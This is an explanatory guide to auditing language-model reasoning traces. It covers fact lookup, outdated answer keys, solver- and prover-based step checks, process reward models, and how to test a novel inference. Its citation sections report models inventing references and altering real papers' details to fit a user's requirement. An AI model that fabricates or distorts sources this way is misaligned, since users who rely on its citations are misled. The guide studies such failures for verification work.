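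One claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had the sentence that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage supported that verdict, the rule changed it to "not enough information".

Searching is also difficult. When the researchers replaced the small store with the full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. An auditor who returns "undecided" should therefore record whether the search found no relevant source or found one that didn't settle the matter, so that the next person knows whether to search again or reread the source.

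### Outdated sources, partial matches and invented citations

A source that was right when somebody wrote it may be wrong now. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took five popular question sets for testing models' knowledge and looked up current answers to the questions whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the set. One set from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that answered "India" would lose a mark. GPT-4o-mini lost marks in this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. (The automatic lookup was right about 90% of the time in a manual check, so these figures are approximate.)

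Facts can change, so the simplest precaution is to date the verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) presents a Japanese test set of 1,913 claims and ties every label to a fixed date for this reason. For example, "India was the most populous country in July 2025" will still be true if another country overtakes it.

Sometimes the trace cites a source, which gives the auditor more to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates whether a cited source exists from whether it supports the claim, and a citation can fail on either or both.

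Failures of the first kind are common. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without a web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did give a reference, the researchers could not find the paper 21.3% of the time.

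Partial matches are harder to catch. In 12.0% of responses, the title belonged to a real paper but no identifier led to it. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. Another 30.9% of responses had a real title and a working identifier, but about half of these had the wrong author list, typically a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. A reader who checked only the title and the first author would have accepted these citations.

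Topaz and colleagues call a paper "fabricated" if its title appears in none of four large indexes. This is stronger evidence of fabrication than an ordinary failed search because the indexes are nearly complete, but a real paper could still be missing from all four. Topaz and colleagues also didn't test whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them, so even a citation with every detail correct might be no evidence for the claim.

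Verdicts of "contradicted" are also worth rechecking. Saeed and Razniewski had a person review 99 of their automatic judge's verdicts, 33 of each kind. The person thought only 24 of the 99 claims were refuted, and so must have disagreed with at least 9 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts. Human labels aren't fully reliable either. For *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), two annotators re-examined a sample of apparent errors by automatic checkers and judged 38% to be either mistakes in the reference labels or debatable cases.

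### Do false facts lead to wrong answers?

In the Google study *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how the facts in a trace affect the answer. They tested three models that could answer with or without writing a trace first. The questions, 1,000 each from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, needed no working out. One example is the year in which the inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame.

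All three gave more correct answers when they wrote a trace. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, for up to 100 attempts. The advantage often grew with *k*, which suggests that the trace helped the model reach correct answers it would almost never have given without one.

The researchers ran two experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the reason. In the first, they replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This dummy text raised the accuracy of single attempts from 20.6% with no trace to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so length seems to matter, probably because every extra word gives the model another round of computation before it answers. The benefit on SimpleQA Verified peaked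 at around 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and no amount of dummy text worked as well as a real trace.

The second experiment tested the content of the traces. The researchers extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the model this list, either in place of the trace or as extra material with reasoning turned off. Both versions did considerably better than meaningless text of the same length, and on EntityQuestions the list worked as well as the full trace when it replaced the trace. For example, the model with reasoning turned off named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine. Gekhman and colleagues use the term "factual priming" for this effect, in which recalling related facts makes the wanted fact easier to recall.

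To test whether false facts do harm, the researchers sampled 100 traces for each question and had a model with web search check every extracted fact separately. They left out traces with no facts or with facts the checker couldn't settle. They counted a trace as clean if all its facts were correct and as faulty if at least one was wrong.

| Question set | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after faulty traces |
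|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could explain this gap, since they may produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared clean and faulty traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They left out questions that the model always or never answered correctly. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of correct answers after faulty traces against the share after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line of slope 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

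The difference within questions therefore looks much smaller than the one in the table. If the fitted line passed through zero, a slope of 0.84 would mean that a question with 50% correct answers after clean traces had 42% after faulty ones. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because some of the plotted shares are based on as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean-trace shares lowers a fitted slope below 1 even when there is no real effect.

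Even a firm association within questions wouldn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. The model might have confused two people with the same name early in the trace, which could have produced both errors. Or it might already have been leaning towards a wrong answer and stated facts that fitted it. The priming experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers changed the model's input, but it compared facts with meaningless text, not true facts with false ones. A direct test would change one true fact in a trace to a false one, leave everything else the same and let the model answer again.

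The checker is another weak point. It was told to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some "faulty" traces may contain only facts that are true but obscure. Questions about obscure subjects are probably also harder, which would widen the gap in the table. The researchers checked only 20 labels by hand, though all 20 were right.

The association is useful even if its cause is unknown. In a simulation, choosing only traces whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So an auditor who finds a false fact in a trace has reason to check the answer more carefully, even if the dependency graph doesn't connect the two.

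### Correct facts and useful steps

Checking whether a recited fact is true does not show whether it helps the model reach the right answer. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) gives a trace of *t* steps one score for correctness and another for usefulness.

The Knowledge Index (KI) is the share of steps that agree with a reference. A language model extracts the fact in each step, turns it into a question, looks up the answer in medical textbooks and judges whether the step is consistent with it. Consistencyᵢ is 1 if step *i* passes and 0 if it doesn't:

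KI = (1/*t*) Σ consistencyᵢ

Information Gain measures how far the steps move a reader towards the correct answer. The reader is a second language model. After each step, the researchers compute *P*ᵢ, the probability that this model gives to the correct answer, and convert it to perplexity. The usual conversion for an answer of *N* tokens is:

PPLᵢ = *P*ᵢ^(−1/*N*)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the reader is choosing between for each token. Information Gain is the average drop in perplexity per step:

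Δ*I* = (1/*t*) Σ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" counts as one token. With invented probabilities, a three-step trace might score as follows:

| Step | Consistent? | Probability of "Canberra" | Perplexity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace | – | 0.20 | 5.00 | – |
| "The capital is not Sydney" | Yes | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| "Canberra was founded in 1788 as the seat of government" | No | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
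| "Australia has six states" | Yes | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

The Knowledge Index is 2/3, or about 0.67, and the Information Gain is (1.00 + 2.75 + 0.00) / 3 = 1.25. The second step is false, since the British founded Sydney in 1788 and work on Canberra began in 1913. It still has the largest gain because it gives the reader the right name. The last step is true but has a gain of zero.

Information Gain therefore measures usefulness, not validity. The formula doesn't depend on whether a step is true or follows from the steps before it, so a lucky guess scores as well as a proof if it makes the right answer equally likely. The average also doesn't reflect what happens in the middle of a trace, because the intermediate perplexities cancel when one adds up the drops, leaving (PPL₀ − PPLₜ)/*t*, which here is (5.00 − 1.25)/3. Two traces with the same starting perplexity, final perplexity and number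 of steps get the same score however different their reasoning, and a correct but unnecessary step lowers it. An auditor also can't compute the score without knowing the correct answer, so it can't be used for open questions such as how to shorten the bakery's queue.

The study used the two scores to compare ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, raised the average Knowledge Index on medical questions from 49.7% to 63.4%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised it to 60.2%. Fine-tuning lowered Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22 in medicine and from 0.13 to 0.09 in maths, an average fall of about 37%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.42 and 0.15. The study's explanation for the fall is redundant steps, which would be expected to lower a score that divides by the number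 of steps.

On four of the five medical tests, accuracy correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with Information Gain (0.897 against 0.465 on PubMedQA). The study covered only variants of one small model, so these figures may not hold for other models. In one comparison, adding reinforcement learning to a model that had learned from DeepSeek R1's output and then been fine-tuned slightly raised its Information Gain, but its Knowledge Index fell from 56.5% to 54.3% and its accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5%.

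### Four ways to get a fact wrong

Looking up a fact can show that it is wrong, but not why the model got it wrong. The reason is a matter of origin, so it doesn't change the verdict. An auditor who can question the model again can often narrow it down:

| What went wrong | What the model does when questioned again |
|---|---|
| It never stored the fact | It fails even when given the original passage up to the missing words |
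| It stored the fact but can't recall it | It completes the passage but fails a direct question |
| It knows the fact but misstated it in the trace | It answers correctly when asked separately |
| It bent the fact to meet a requirement | It answers correctly once the requirement is gone |

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measured the first two failures, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even after thinking. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that these models had stored but couldn't recall directly. These results may overstate the difference between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four.

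Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. An auditor with little time should therefore check obscure facts before famous ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, studied facts that a model knows but misstates while reasoning. They gave 2,500 problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, and had a larger model find the faulty step behind each wrong answer. If the fault was factual, the larger model turned the fact into a standalone question for the small model to answer. The small model solved 66.32% of the problems. In 22.76% it misstated a fact that it then got right in isolation, in 3.80% it didn't know the fact, and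 in 7.12% the faulty step conflicted with its context. Misstatements of known facts made up 68% of the failures, or 59% when a different model was the judge.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning misleads the model. A second experiment gives this some support, since adding irrelevant conditions to school maths problems cut the same model's accuracy from 89.69% to 75.13%. But asking for the fact again in isolation also gives the model a second try. A model that gets a fact wrong one time in three will usually get it right on the next attempt, whatever the context. Having the model regenerate the faulty step several times in its original context would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

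Thinking can also turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to general-knowledge questions with and without a trace. Writing a trace changed 11.74% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. The traces that made a right answer wrong often contained phrases such as "But wait".

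The last failure is a true fact that doesn't fit what the user asked for. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, where much of the best-known work is published at conferences. The models had to fill in every field, so they couldn't answer "I don't know".

| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
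|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, openly not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models broke the rule far less often but altered the details of more real papers to fit it. One model cited the conference paper on Autoformer, a forecasting method, as an IEEE journal article, with a made-up volume and page numbers. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

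These results don't show that reasoning makes models less truthful in general. With reasoning, the number of fully accurate references rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison establishing that a particular change improved a model's reasoning while making it less factually reliable. Niimi didn't examine the traces, so we don't know how the models came to alter the papers.

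Altered facts are easy to miss because most of their details are right. Niimi gives the example of a lawyer who asks for a binding precedent and receives a real lower-court ruling described as a Supreme Court decision. Searching for the case name would confirm that the case exists, so an auditor should first check the detail the user's request depends on, which here is the court.

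## Checking applied conclusions

An applied conclusion must pass three tests:

1. It follows from its stated support alone.
2. The rule behind it is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.
3. The rule's conditions hold in this case.

The café's bill of €19.24 passes all three checks. Multiplying 52 by 0.37 gives 19.24. The number of rolls times the price gives the total as long as every roll costs the same, and the baker quoted a single price.

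The claim that 1900 was a leap year fails the second test if the auditor writes the rule as "Every year divisible by four is a leap year", and the third if the rule includes the exception for century years. An auditor should write out the full rule, because a wrong step can look correct when checked against a shortened version.

None of the three tests asks whether the premises are true. That needs a separate check, and it gets a separate verdict.

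### Entailment and the search for a counterexample

Entailment means that the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Logicians write it as

*S* ⊨ *C*

where *S* is the set of premises and *C* is the conclusion. A solver is a program that can test for entailment by looking for a counterexample. It takes the premises, adds the denial of the conclusion, and searches for a case in which all of these statements hold together. If no such case exists, the premises entail the conclusion. If the solver finds one, they don't, and the case often shows what is missing.

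Suppose a trace contains this argument:

- Premise 1: Every customer who orders more than 50 rolls gets free delivery.
- Premise 2: The café ordered 52 rolls.
- Conclusion: The café gets free delivery.

The solver adds "The café does not get free delivery" and looks for a case that fits all three statements. There is none, because 52 is more than 50, so the conclusion follows. If the trace had cited only premise 1, the solver would have found a case, such as one in which the café orders ten rolls and pays for delivery. The conclusion would still be true, but the cited premise wouldn't entail it.

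If the premises contradict each other, the solver will accept any conclusion. Suppose the trace also cites an old invoice as showing that the café does not get free delivery. The premises now can't all be true, so no case satisfies them and there can be no counterexample. The solver would report that they entail free delivery, but also any unrelated claim, such as that the café sells bicycles. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, therefore first have the solver check that the stated support is consistent, and they don't count a step as passing if it isn't. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which describes a way of training models on a solver's feedback, includes a similar check before any step is tested.

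### Testing each step with a theorem prover

A trace has to be in a formal language before a solver can test it. One approach is to translate the whole problem at once, but then a single bad formula can spoil everything. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, translate and test one step at a time. They gave five language models logic problems, each with a list of premises and a hypothesis. The task was to decide whether the hypothesis was true, false or uncertain given the premises. Their system has three stages:

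1. The model writes a list of steps and a verdict. Each step states a claim, the premises or earlier steps that support it, and the kind of inference it makes.
2. A language model translates each step and its cited support into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "every", "some", "not" and "or". A theorem prover then tries to derive the claim from that support alone.
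3. If the model's verdict was "uncertain", the prover tries to prove the hypothesis, and then its denial, from the original premises and the accepted steps. The system never changes a verdict of "true" or "false".

The system averaged 88.4% accuracy on FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, and 78.8% on ProverQA, which has longer chains of reasoning. The best rival method scored 83.1% and 73.9%.

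For an auditor, the second stage is the most useful. The prover accepted about 93% of the steps, but the rate varied a great deal with the kind of inference:

| Kind of step, as labelled by the model | Example | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction introduction | A; B; so A and B | 1.9% |
| Conjunction elimination | A and B; so A | 2.5% |
| Modus ponens | If A then B; A; so B | 2.8% |
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not A; so B | 4.0% |
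| Universal instantiation | Every dog barks; so if Rex is a dog, he barks | 11.5% |
| Compound step | Several inferences at once | 21.5% |
| Semantic equivalence | The same claim in other words | 28.7% |

Steps presented as mere rewording failed most often, although they look the most harmless. In one case, the model went from "Beijing is located in Northern China" to "Beijing is not located in southern China" and labelled the step a semantic equivalence. Most readers would accept it, but it needs the premise that nowhere is in both regions, which the problem didn't supply.

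The prover can fail to accept a true step because the translation is unusable or time runs out, so Canoğlu and Qara leave rejected steps out instead of treating them as false.

Acceptance has a limit too, because an accepted step may rest on a rejected one. In one problem, all restaurants popular among local residents have ratings greater than 9. The model applied this rule to Subway, and the prover rejected the step because no premise said that Subway was a restaurant. The prover then accepted a later step that used the rejected one to conclude that Subway has a rating greater than 9, because acceptance means only that a claim is true if the support it cites is true. On FOLIO, 12.8% of accepted steps cited at least one rejected step, compared with 4.7% on ProverQA and 1.5% on ProofWriter, a set of simpler, computer-generated problems.

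An auditor can solve this problem by using the dependency graph to mark a step as established only when the step and everything it depends on have passed, and as conditional otherwise. In the Subway case, adding the missing premise would probably allow every step in the chain to be marked as established.

The share of accepted steps also gives some indication of whether to trust the answer. On FOLIO, the models' own verdicts were right 87.4% of the time when the prover accepted every step and 78.5% when it accepted only some. On ProverQA the figures were 65.3% and 57.1%, so about a third of the verdicts were wrong even when every step was valid. In most of these cases the model seems to have stopped too early, answering "uncertain" when a few more steps would have settled the question. An auditor can't detect an unfinished argument by checking steps one at a time, and so also has to check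 that the last step reaches the answer.

### What a failed check usually means

A failed entailment check may not indicate a reasoning error. Ansari and Liza tested whether it does, using human-written arguments that other researchers treat as a standard for judging models. The arguments came from P-FOLIO, which adds step-by-step derivations to the FOLIO problems. Each step lists the premises or earlier steps it relies on.

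They kept 386 derivations whose problems had a definite answer and a usable formal version. A language model translated the steps, and the solver Z3 tested each one against its stated support. Of these derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed every check. Some of the others failed because they contained steps that the available formal vocabulary couldn't express or referred to steps that didn't exist.

Z3 could test 1,305 individual steps, and 230 of them did not follow from their stated support. Ansari and Liza then retested these against all the original premises of the problem, leaving out the earlier steps so that a mistake in one of those couldn't support a later claim. This time, 191 (83%) passed. In one, the writer concluded that a German politician had sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The writer had cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both,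 but not the premise that he was a German politician.

The researchers examined the remaining 39 steps by hand:

| Cause | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the person's reasoning | 21 | From "this song is not classical music from the 12th century", the writer concluded that it is not from the 12th century |
| Error in translating the step | 11 | The premises treated "Wildfeed" as a kind of program, but the translation treated it as the name of one |
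| Error in the dataset's formal premises | 7 | The text called Bob a businessman, but the formula said only "business person" |

Only 21 of the 230 failures, about 9%, were confirmed errors of reasoning. Some of the 191 could also involve bad reasoning, since a person can reason badly and still reach a correct claim. The most common cause by far was an incomplete citation.

Models leave out citations too. In Canoğlu and Qara's experiments, 11.6% of rejected steps and 1.7% of accepted ones came with an explanation that mentioned a premise or earlier step missing from the step's list of supports. Omissions detectable this way account for a much smaller share of failures than incomplete citation does in the human derivations, though the two studies measured it differently.

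These results suggest an order of work for a step that fails:

1. Test it again using everything the user supplied and every fact already checked. If it passes, add the missing citation.
2. If it still fails, compare the formula with the original sentence and correct any mistranslation.
3. Write down the premise that would make the step follow. If it is an ordinary fact, such as that Subway is a restaurant, add it to the list as a recited fact and look it up. If nobody has established it, relabel the step as a novel inference.
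4. Record an error if the missing premise is false or the step misuses its rule.

The original failure is still worth recording after a repair. It shows that the trace didn't justify the claim as written, even if the claim is true.

### Errors in translation

A solver's result is reliable only if the formulas it receives match the original reasoning. Ansari and Liza instructed their translating model to copy each step exactly and not to correct mistakes, because a correction could turn an invalid step into a valid one. For 50 steps that had passed, they then compared the translation with the original sentence. They judged 46 translations (92%) faithful. Three made a stronger claim than the original, and one changed the meaning. Because the sample is small, the true share of faithful translations could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%.

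Small words cause much of the trouble. For example, "either A or B" sometimes allows both and sometimes doesn't. One ProverQA problem included the rule that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. The intended meaning was one or the other but not both. The translation allowed both, which made the premises contradict one another, and the prover then derived that Michelle was creative when the correct answer was that she wasn't.

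Contradictions of this kind explain most of the mistakes the system in *Prove What You Can* made when it replaced a verdict of "uncertain". It replaced 378 of these verdicts, and 52 of the new answers were wrong. In 41 of those 52, the formal premises were contradictory. Another 28 answers also rested on contradictory premises and were correct only by luck. A consistency check before each proof would have caught all 69 cases.

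Remarks about the argument itself can also be mistranslated into formulas. "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice" means that this conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, but in one case the translation produced a formula that could never be true. The remark makes no claim about Charlie, so an auditor should leave remarks like it off the list of claims.

Some researchers reduce the translation problem by having the model write its reasoning in a more regular form. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a system in which a parser converts logical expressions written by the model into input for standard provers. This conversion is mechanical, but the model can still write an expression that doesn't match the sentence it should represent. A good way for an auditor to catch this is to translate the expression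 back into plain words without looking at the original sentence, then compare the two.

### Combining programs with language models

Many traces mix calculations with steps that are hard to express in logic. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such traces in which a program checks whatever it can and a language model checks the rest.

The system converts a trace into four types of step. A "compute" step contains a formula, which the program evaluates and compares with the result in the trace. An "assume" step introduces information from the problem. A "deduce" step lists its premises and a pattern of inference, and a language model judges whether the claim follows. A "conclude" step gives the answer. The program also checks that no step relies on a later one, and that conditions such as "the robot never enters this square" hold throughout.

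The conversion uses two calls to a language model. The first extracts the facts and conditions from the problem without seeing the trace, and the second translates the trace. If one call did both, the model might leave out a condition that the trace had broken, which would make the trace look valid. Separating the calls raised success on a set of robot-planning tasks from 88.44% to 94.67%, but made little difference on maths and questions about family relationships.

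How much a program can check varies by subject. A program handled 80.7% of the calculation checks on problems from AIME, an American maths competition, but only 2.8% on the family questions, which depend almost entirely on reading a story.

Zhong and colleagues used the system to send errors back to the model for repair. With their strongest model, success on the planning tasks rose from 60.33% to 89.33%, and the number of AIME problems solved rose from 25 to 27 out of 30. On the family questions, accuracy rose from 36.00% to 70.00%, but a simpler method, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer, did just as well. When they replaced the mechanical checks with a language model's judgment, success on the largest planning tasks fell from 82% to 77%. These results suggest that checking with programs helps most where there are many calculations or conditions to track.

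In a separate test on school maths problems, the system accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. An auditor can therefore use its verdicts to decide where to look, but shouldn't treat them as final.

This approach is better than a logic solver alone when a trace combines numbers with everyday language, because the other steps can still be checked if one can't be translated for the solver. A solver is better when all the rules are explicit, because its verdict then depends on the translation but not on how a language model rates each inference.

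### Learned step checkers

Another option is to train a model to judge steps directly. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this in *RECEVAL*. They used a model trained to estimate whether one sentence follows from another, and scored each chain by its weakest step. They found strict entailment too harsh for everyday writing, which often leaves premises out, so they also measured how easily a reader could get from the premises to the conclusion.

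The current form of learned checker is the process reward model, which evaluates every step of a solution rather than only the final answer, as older reward models did. Developers use process reward models mainly to train other models and to choose between candidate solutions, but auditors can also use them to find suspicious steps.

The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions to maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, the checker must find the first wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. If *a* is its accuracy on faulty solutions and *b* its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

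F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

This formula gives a low score to a checker that approves almost everything. For example, one general model accepted 97.3% of the correct olympiad solutions but found the first error in only 19.5% of the faulty ones. The average of these two figures is 58.4%, but the F1 is 32.5%.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, compare many checkers on this test. The table gives their average F1 over all four sets of problems and their accuracy on Omni-MATH, the hardest set:

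| Checker | Year | Average F1 | First error found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions approved, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 2024 | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 2025 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| R-PRM-7B | 2025 | 70.4 | 55.5% | 65.6% |
| GenPRM-7B | 2025 | 74.3 | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8 | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| o1-mini, a general reasoning model | 2024 | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

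Learned checkers improved quickly up to 2025 and only slightly after that. The best one still misses or misplaces the first error in more than a quarter of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. It also scores well below o1-mini, which had no special training for the task. The comparison includes no general models from 2026, which probably do better still. An auditor with access to a strong general model therefore has little reason to prefer a small specialised checker, except its lower cost.

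GPRM's new feature is that it uses later steps, as well as its own verdicts on earlier steps, to judge each step. In the researchers' analysis, giving the checker the later steps cut the share of cases in which it placed the error at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. Later steps can show that the model was only trying out an idea that it went on to correct, though they can't make an invalid inference valid.

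These scores apply only to maths. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 process reward models and several general models on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, in which trained annotators had marked the errors. Both kinds of model were markedly worse at finding errors in these solutions than in maths. Process reward models tended to overlook errors, while general models tended to report errors that weren't there. An auditor might therefore give more weight to objections from process reward models and to approvals from general models.

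A learned checker's accuracy also depends on its training labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on automatically guessed step labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, while the best checker in the comparison was trained on a lot of additional step-level data.

The main reason to use learned checkers anyway is that formal methods don't extend to many of the subjects people ask models about (*Verify to Amplify*, 2026). A learned checker also needs no translation and can quickly sort through thousands of traces. It would probably accept that Subway is a restaurant without being told. But when the missing premise is doubtful, a solver is the better choice because it doesn't assume premises it wasn't given.

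### Where applied conclusions go wrong

An applied conclusion can be wrong even when the calculation is correct, because the rule was used outside its conditions. Suppose a bakery has two ovens, each with a one in ten chance of breaking down this month. A trace multiplies the two chances to get a one in a hundred chance that both will break down. This rule requires the breakdowns to be independent. If both ovens share an old fuse box, the real probability could be much higher. A calculator won't catch this mistake, and neither will a solver if the formal rule leaves out the condition. If each condition is written as a separate premise, the solver will reject the step until the trace includes support for independence.

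A model may also choose the wrong rule from a large collection, such as a tax code or a company's policies. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* with RuleWorld, a set of 4.94 million invented rules such as "entering a forest sets an entity on fire". The rules are deliberately odd so that models can't rely on what they already know. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 77.6%. On questions that required a chain of rules, written in ordinary language, they scored 46.7% and 64.3%.

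The researchers also gave three other models only the rules that each question needed. Accuracy rose from 51–68% with 1,000 rules to 74–90%. Finding the right rule was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the models also misapplied rules when they had only the relevant ones. Familiar rules may be easier to apply than invented ones, but when a trace relies on a long rulebook, an auditor should still look up the rule it used and search for others that cover the same case, particularly exceptions.

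The Beijing and Subway examples are both faulty because they leave a premise unstated. Anyone can confirm that Subway is a restaurant, but whether a city in Northern China could also count as southern depends on how the problem defines its regions.

When a step combines several inferences, it is easier to lose track of what they rest on. In Canoğlu and Qara's study, the model's explanation mentioned a support missing from its list in 25.5% of the rejected compound steps and 4.2% of the accepted ones. Suppose the bakery trace had said only, "Four baker's dozens at 37 cents each come to €17.76." The total is wrong. Splitting the step into single inferences gives 4 × 12 = 48 rolls and 48 × €0.37 = €17.76. Both calculations are correct, but a baker's dozen is 13, not 12.

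**Valid reasoning from a false fact.** The divided bakery step also shows this failure, because the model took a baker's dozen to be twelve. The auditor should record the fact as false, both calculations as valid, and the total as unsupported. Sun and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first error in each solution, partly because it is often unclear whether a later step that uses a wrong result is itself wrong. Judging facts and inferences separately avoids that difficulty. It also makes the error easier to fix, because the auditor can change 12 to 13 and rerun the same two calculations to get €19.24.

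The first errors the annotators marked also show which checks are likely to be most useful in each subject. In biology, 43.5% of these errors involved incorrect outside knowledge, so looking up facts should catch many of them. In chemistry, 46.5% were miscalculations, which a program can find. In the deductive logic problems, 85.7% were conclusions that didn't follow from the available information, and a solver is best suited to finding those.

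## Checking the support for a novel inference

Once a step has been labelled a novel inference, the auditor still has to find out how much support its bridging assumption has. This takes six steps:

1. Verify the facts that the inference takes from each field.
2. Write out the bridging assumption.
3. Check that the key terms mean the same in both fields.
4. Check that the conditions behind the facts also hold in the new case.
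5. List rival explanations.
6. Name an observation that would count against the claim.

The first five steps can show that an inference is broken, but not that it is sound. A claim about the world gains support only when somebody runs a test whose result could have counted against it.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers clamp shut in the cold. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people who have it. He had run no experiment. He had found two sets of medical articles that fitted together although neither cited the other. One of the links, as Swanson and Smalheiser explained in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), was the viscosity, or thickness, of the blood:

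| Claim | Status in 1986 |
|---|---|
| Eicosapentaenoic acid, a fat in fish oil, can lower blood viscosity | Published, in the articles on fish oil |
| Some people with Raynaud's have abnormally high blood viscosity | Published, in the articles on Raynaud's |
| Lowering their viscosity by as much as fish oil does would reduce their attacks | Bridging assumption |
| Fish oil might help people with Raynaud's | New |

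An auditor would first look up the two published facts and keep their qualifiers. Neither fact implies that everyone with Raynaud's has thick blood, or that thick blood triggers the attacks.

The bridging assumption is that high viscosity helps cause the attacks rather than just accompanying them, that fish oil lowers it enough to matter, and that no other effect of fish oil cancels the benefit. The last part can be false even when every link in the chain is true. Swanson and Smalheiser later met this problem with the painkiller indomethacin. Clinical evidence suggested that it might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but they found an indirect link suggesting that another of its effects could worsen patients' thinking.

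The third step shows that the word "Raynaud's" is ambiguous, because it covers two conditions. Primary Raynaud's occurs by itself, while secondary Raynaud's accompanies another disease, such as scleroderma. A finding about one may not apply to the other, so the auditor should check which form the patients with thick blood had.

The conditions to compare include the dose, the people studied and the temperature. Blood thickens as it cools, so a reduction measured at body temperature might be larger or smaller in a cold finger.

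Fish oil might also relieve Raynaud's without thinning the blood. In *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*, Belch, Shaw and colleagues gave patients evening primrose oil because it supplies a fatty acid that the body can turn into prostaglandin E1. Doctors had already treated Raynaud's with infusions of prostaglandin E1. If fish oil worked in a similar way, a successful trial would support Swanson's conclusion but not the reasoning about viscosity.

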